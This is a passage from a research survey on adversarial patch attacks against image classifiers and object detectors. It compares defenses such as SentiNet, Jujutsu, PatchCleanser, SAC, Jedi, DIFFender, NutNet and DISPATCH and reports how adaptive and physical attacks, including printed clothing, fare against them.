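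Work on object detection helps explain why ordinary patches are so conspicuous. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) studied patches that hide a person from the detector YOLO. Its filter paints the 15% of pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores gray. Half of the 100 test images contained a patch, and YOLO missed the person in all of those without the filter. With the filter, it found the person in 96 of the 100 images.

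Liang and colleagues then found that, for about half of the patch's pixels, the change that lowers YOLO's confidence that an object is present also raises the Grad-CAM score. The same was true of only 7.9% of ordinary pixels. High saliency was thus a by-product of an optimization that did nothing to avoid it. When they adjusted the pixels to keep the Grad-CAM score low as well, the new patches evaded the filter that Liang and colleagues had themselves proposed.

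### Projected light against a rebuilt SentiNet

*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) does test the full pipeline, but with a different kind of attack. A projector shines a computed pattern onto a stop sign so that classifiers no longer recognize it. The team rebuilt SentiNet for two small traffic-sign networks and tested it on 100 attacked video frames for each network and lighting level. The attack evaded detection in over 95% of frames on average, and in at least 93% in every setting.

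Lovisotto and colleagues had not tuned the projection against SentiNet. They attribute its success to the large area the light affects, and SentiNet's designers had already conceded that large patches were a weakness. The rebuilt system also used a different saliency method, XRAI, because Grad-CAM's masks were too coarse on these networks. The result shows that SentiNet is a poor defense against projectors, but it is little evidence of how well SentiNet works against stickers.

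These experiments undermine SentiNet's core claim that a patch must be salient to work on many images. They don't directly refute the claim that the complete system catches compact universal patches optimized to evade it, because none of them tested such a patch against every step of the defense.

### Jujutsu: finding the patch and repainting it

Jujutsu, a defense by Chen and colleagues, uses the same two ideas as SentiNet and adds a repair step. It computes a saliency map from the gradient at each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. It then averages the map over neighboring pixels, which favors dense clusters over isolated peaks. Jujutsu draws a box covering about 20% of the image around the map's highest point and copies the box's contents into the least salient part of two clean images. If both get the same label as the suspect image, it treats the box as a patch.

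To repair the image, Jujutsu blanks out some or all of the pixels in the box, and a generative network fills them in with plausible content based on the surroundings. If the label changes, Jujutsu returns the new one; otherwise, it treats the detection as a false alarm.

With the whole box repainted, Jujutsu detected 96.9% of static universal patches covering 5% to 7% of an ImageNet image, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of clean images. It recovered the correct label on 77.5% of attacked images, compared with 53.9% for Local Gradients Smoothing. These percentages count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. Chen and colleagues had very limited success extending Jujutsu to untargeted attacks.

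They ran two adaptive attacks with 7% patches. The first penalized saliency inside the patch, much as Subramanya and colleagues had done. Because this saliency map is a gradient, lowering it requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero in networks whose units set negative values to zero. Chen and colleagues replaced those units with a smooth curve in the backward pass, as in BPDA. Average success across four image datasets was 99% against undefended networks and 4.9% against defended ones.

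That number comes from an attack that Chen and colleagues scaled down to save time. They trained each patch on 200 images instead of 2,000 and averaged the saliency map over 5 noisy copies instead of 50, after checking that 5 copies were enough to find the salient regions. One patch still took about 18 days, and they estimate the full procedure would have taken 540. An attacker with more computing power could search much further.

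Their second attack used patches trained to keep working after Jujutsu had blanked out half of the box, and it succeeded 48% of the time against that setting. When Jujutsu repainted the whole box, success fell to 22%, compared with 4.9% for the attack designed to avoid detection. Training for partial masking had made the patches less reliable, so they more often failed to change the labels of the two clean images, which let them escape detection. On ImageNet, 23.5% of the attacked images went undetected. The 4.9% is therefore the success rate of one weak attack. Dutta and Zhang later reported high success rates against Jujutsu with patches that blend into the picture.

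## Have later detectors and certified defenses held up?

Certified defenses have held up within their threat models, but those models exclude some attacks that anyone with a printer can carry out. Later defenses that detect and remove patches do well against static ones. Much of the evidence that these defenses survive adaptive attacks comes from their own designers, and other researchers have since defeated several of them.

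### Certificates from intervals

After breaking Digital Watermarking and Local Gradients Smoothing, Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defense against patches. It uses interval bound propagation. For a given patch position, each covered pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its actual value. The verifier then passes these ranges through the network. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $c$ have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

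$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute value of each weight. At the last layer, the verifier computes the smallest possible margin, which is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. It repeats this for every patch position and keeps the worst result. If the worst margin is positive for every rival, no patch of that size can change the label.

Suppose an image has two pixels, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, the patch covers one of them, and the margin is $2a - b$. If the patch covers $b$, the margin lies between 0.6 and 1.6, so it stays positive whatever the attacker does. If the patch covers $a$, the margin ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so the image gets no certificate.

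In this example the attacker really can change the label by making $a$ black. In deeper networks the verifier also rejects images that are safe. If two units both equal $b$ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. Chiang and colleagues reduce the effect of this looseness by training the network to make its worst-case margins large.

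They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The patch measured 5 by 5 pixels, about 2.5% of the image, and could appear anywhere:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Static attack | Attack through the defense | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 0.4% | – | – |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 51.2% | 22.1% | 0.5% | – |
| Digital Watermarking | 45.3% | 59.3% | 15.6% | – |
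| Interval bounds | 33.9% | – | 29.1% | 24.9% |

The certified network has no separate defense step, so an ordinary gradient attack already optimizes through the whole network. Its guaranteed accuracy of 24.9% is higher than the 15.6% that Digital Watermarking kept under adaptive attack.

The method cuts clean accuracy to about half that of the undefended network. A larger network, trained on only a sample of patch positions to save time, reached 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy. Chiang and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

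### Masking the image twice

The PatchCleanser defense (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies predictions on full-size photographs and works with any classifier. It uses a set of masks arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it appears.

PatchCleanser first applies each mask in a set to the image separately and classifies each result. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every mask in the set, one at a time, as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match that minority label, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

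PatchCleanser's guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. Let $M$ be a mask that covers the patch, so the classifier gives the correct label when $M$ is applied. A mask that produces a wrong minority label fails the second round, because adding $M$ hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is itself in the minority, $M$ passes the second round, because no second mask can uncover the patch. PatchCleanser therefore returns the correct label in every case.

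On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with around 55% for the best earlier certified defenses. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a single square patch that covers 2% of the image and can be placed anywhere on it.

### Patches in several pieces

PatchCleanser's proof requires a single mask to cover the entire patch. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) violates this assumption by scattering small pieces of the patch across the image. The attack hides parts of the image during optimization so that the pieces still work when a mask covers some of them.

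PatchCleanser's accuracy was 10.2% with masks of the same total area as the pieces when the pieces covered 3% of an ImageNet picture in total. It was 1.2% when they covered 6%. An ordinary LaVAN patch covering 3% left accuracy at 89.1%. Scattering alone was less effective, as an older attack that uses several stickers left accuracy at 56.4%.

He and colleagues also printed the pieces and stuck them onto two photographs of street signs. The pieces covered 12% of the picture, and PatchCleanser labeled at most 2.4% of 1,000 video frames correctly.

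The proof covers only a patch that fits under one mask, so these results don't contradict it. PatchCleanser can apply several masks at once, but this quickly becomes impractical. With 36 mask positions, certifying an image takes 630 runs of the classifier for one patch, about 198,000 for two and more than 25 million for three. He et al. tried a faster version with two masks and a single round, but it raised accuracy against the 3% attack only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

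A wrong label can also pass PatchCleanser's certification check. When the pieces and masks both covered 3%, 49.8% of the attacked images received a wrong label that passed the check. Xiang and colleagues designed the check for clean test images with known labels, and they say it does not guarantee the label of an individual image in deployment.

### How newer detectors find a patch

Most of the newer empirical defenses protect object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. A common attack puts a patch on a person so that the detector misses them. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares many of these defenses, including five that look for different signs of a patch:

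- SAC (Segment and Complete) uses a network trained on example patches to outline suspicious pixels, and then fills in the outline.
- Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, where pixel values are unusually hard to predict.
- PAD looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and compress differently, and uses a general segmentation model to outline them.
- DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model, a type of image generator, with one prompt to locate the patch and another to restore the image.
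- NutNet divides the image into blocks and masks those that a network trained to reconstruct clean images reproduces badly.

The benchmark covers 11 defenses, 13 attacks and 11 object detectors, with 94,000 images. The researchers built the patches against the undefended detectors, so the main results are static. They also ran a separate adaptive test, which they report as a chart and in words. The table gives average precision for detecting people, averaged over the detectors:

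| Defense | No patch | Static patches | Who designed the adaptive attack | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | NutNet's designers | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | Benchmark team | Largely unaffected |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 86.6% | 71.6% | Benchmark team | Easily bypassed |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% | SAC's designers | Easily bypassed |
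| Jedi | 87.9% | 58.9% | Jedi's designers | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | 86.6% | 56.2% | DIFFender's designers | Less affected than NutNet |

The strong static result for Local Gradients Smoothing, 71.6%, comes from a modified version of the 2018 defense. The benchmark team kept the defense's method of finding patches but covered them the way the other defenses do, because many modern attacks use smooth patches, which the original darkening step doesn't remove well. The result shows that sharp contrasts still reveal many static patches.

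SAC's result depends heavily on its training examples. Its precision was only 4.2% against a printed cloak pattern absent from its training data. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's more varied patches, which also did not include the cloak, raised precision to 71.3%.

In static tests, the newer empirical defenses can also outperform certified ones. In a test on the detector YOLOv3 with one patch per person, precision was 87.4% with NutNet and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker, a certified defense. This comparison covers only one attack and does not account for ObjectSeeker's guarantee.

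### How strong were the adaptive attacks?

The benchmark team tested SAC, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet with the adaptive attacks from the original papers. Reusing those attacks checks whether the published results hold up, but not whether a better attack exists. The favorable results for Jedi and DIFFender are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

PAD's result is also hard to interpret. The team could not obtain gradients through its segmentation model, so they made patches that blended into their surroundings. They do not describe trying a smooth approximation of that model, as in BPDA, so it is unclear whether PAD is hard to fool or only hard to attack with gradients. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. In physical tests it often mistook people for patches, and several other defenses did better.

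Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, give another reason to doubt the original adaptive tests. Many detectors flag anything above a single threshold, and an attacker can aim to stay just below it. SpaNN applies 20 thresholds to the network's first-layer activations and records how the clusters of strong activations change between them. A small network then uses these changes to detect attacks.

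Byrd Victorica and colleagues, who designed SpaNN, ran an adaptive attack that rewarded patches for hiding people and for lowering SpaNN's detection score. As the patches got better at evading SpaNN, their ability to hide people fell even faster. The same patches also evaded versions of Jedi and of Themis, an earlier defense that looks for dense activity in the first layer. Both defenses detected the patches at rates well below those their own papers had reported under adaptive attack, even though the patches had not been optimized against either one.

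Part of that drop may be harmless. SpaNN's detection rate includes patches that fail to hide anyone, and the rates for Jedi and Themis probably do too. Jedi and Themis raise an alarm only if covering the suspicious region changes the detector's output, so they can miss a patch that has no effect.

### Patches that work without targeting each defense

Dutta and Zhang tested *IAP*'s blended patches against six defenses on ImageNet. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 78.6% of cases with Jedi, 89.8% with Digital Watermarking, and between 98.6% and 100% with SAC, DIFFender, Jujutsu and DiffPAD, another diffusion-based defense. A conspicuous LaVAN patch succeeded in 3.8% of cases with SAC and 53.2% with DIFFender.

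Dutta and Zhang call the attack white-box, but the attacker knew only the classifier. They made the patches in advance, without optimizing through any of the defenses, so the results are static. An adaptive attack could do at least as well. However, the patches were large, covering 14% of the image, and each was fitted to a single image.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tests an even larger physical attack. The researchers designed a pattern on a computer model of a clothed person, printed it on fabric and made the fabric into a shirt and trousers. They optimized the pattern against three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN: one undefended, one trained on adversarial examples, and one with FNC, a defense that limits unusually strong activations. They then filmed two people turning around in the clothes.

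The clothes hid the wearer from the undefended detector in 96.1% of frames, and from each of nine defended versions in at least 64.8%. The rate was 82.8% with Local Gradients Smoothing and 87.5% with Jedi. It stayed at 96.1% with SAC and with NAPGuard, which uses an object detector trained to find patches.

The optimization included only two of the nine defenses, but the resulting pattern also defeated the other seven. Adding those two to the optimization, rather than targeting only the undefended detector, raised the clothes' success rate from 5.5% to 64.8% of frames against the adversarially trained detector and from 28.1% to 82.8% against Local Gradients Smoothing.

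These results show that an attacker can use clothing to defeat several defenses at once without knowing which one a camera uses. The same defenses might still work against small patches, because clothing covers far more of a person than a sticker does.

### Defenses that report surviving

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense that doesn't need to recognize a patch by its appearance. It divides the image into a checkerboard, and a diffusion model redraws the white squares using the black ones as context, then the black squares using the white ones. The defense combines the two results into a new image and measures how much each pixel changed. It sorts the pixels into a group with large changes and a group with small ones, and replaces only the first group. Replacing a harmless area by mistake does little harm, since the redrawn content usually resembles the original.

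Across three attacks and three detectors, average precision under static attack was 89.3% with DisPatch, 87.2% with PAD and 68.6% with no defense. DisPatch takes about a third of a second per image, while PAD took more than a minute on the same hardware. In an indoor test with a printed patch, the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 fell from 99% to 20%. The static patches were fairly weak, though, since undefended detectors averaged only 30.7% in the 2025 benchmark.

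Ma and colleagues also report strong robustness to adaptive attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that its defense survives adaptive attacks. Both teams ran the adaptive tests on their own defenses. The 2025 benchmark, the clothing experiment and the tests of IAP and SpaNN include neither defense.
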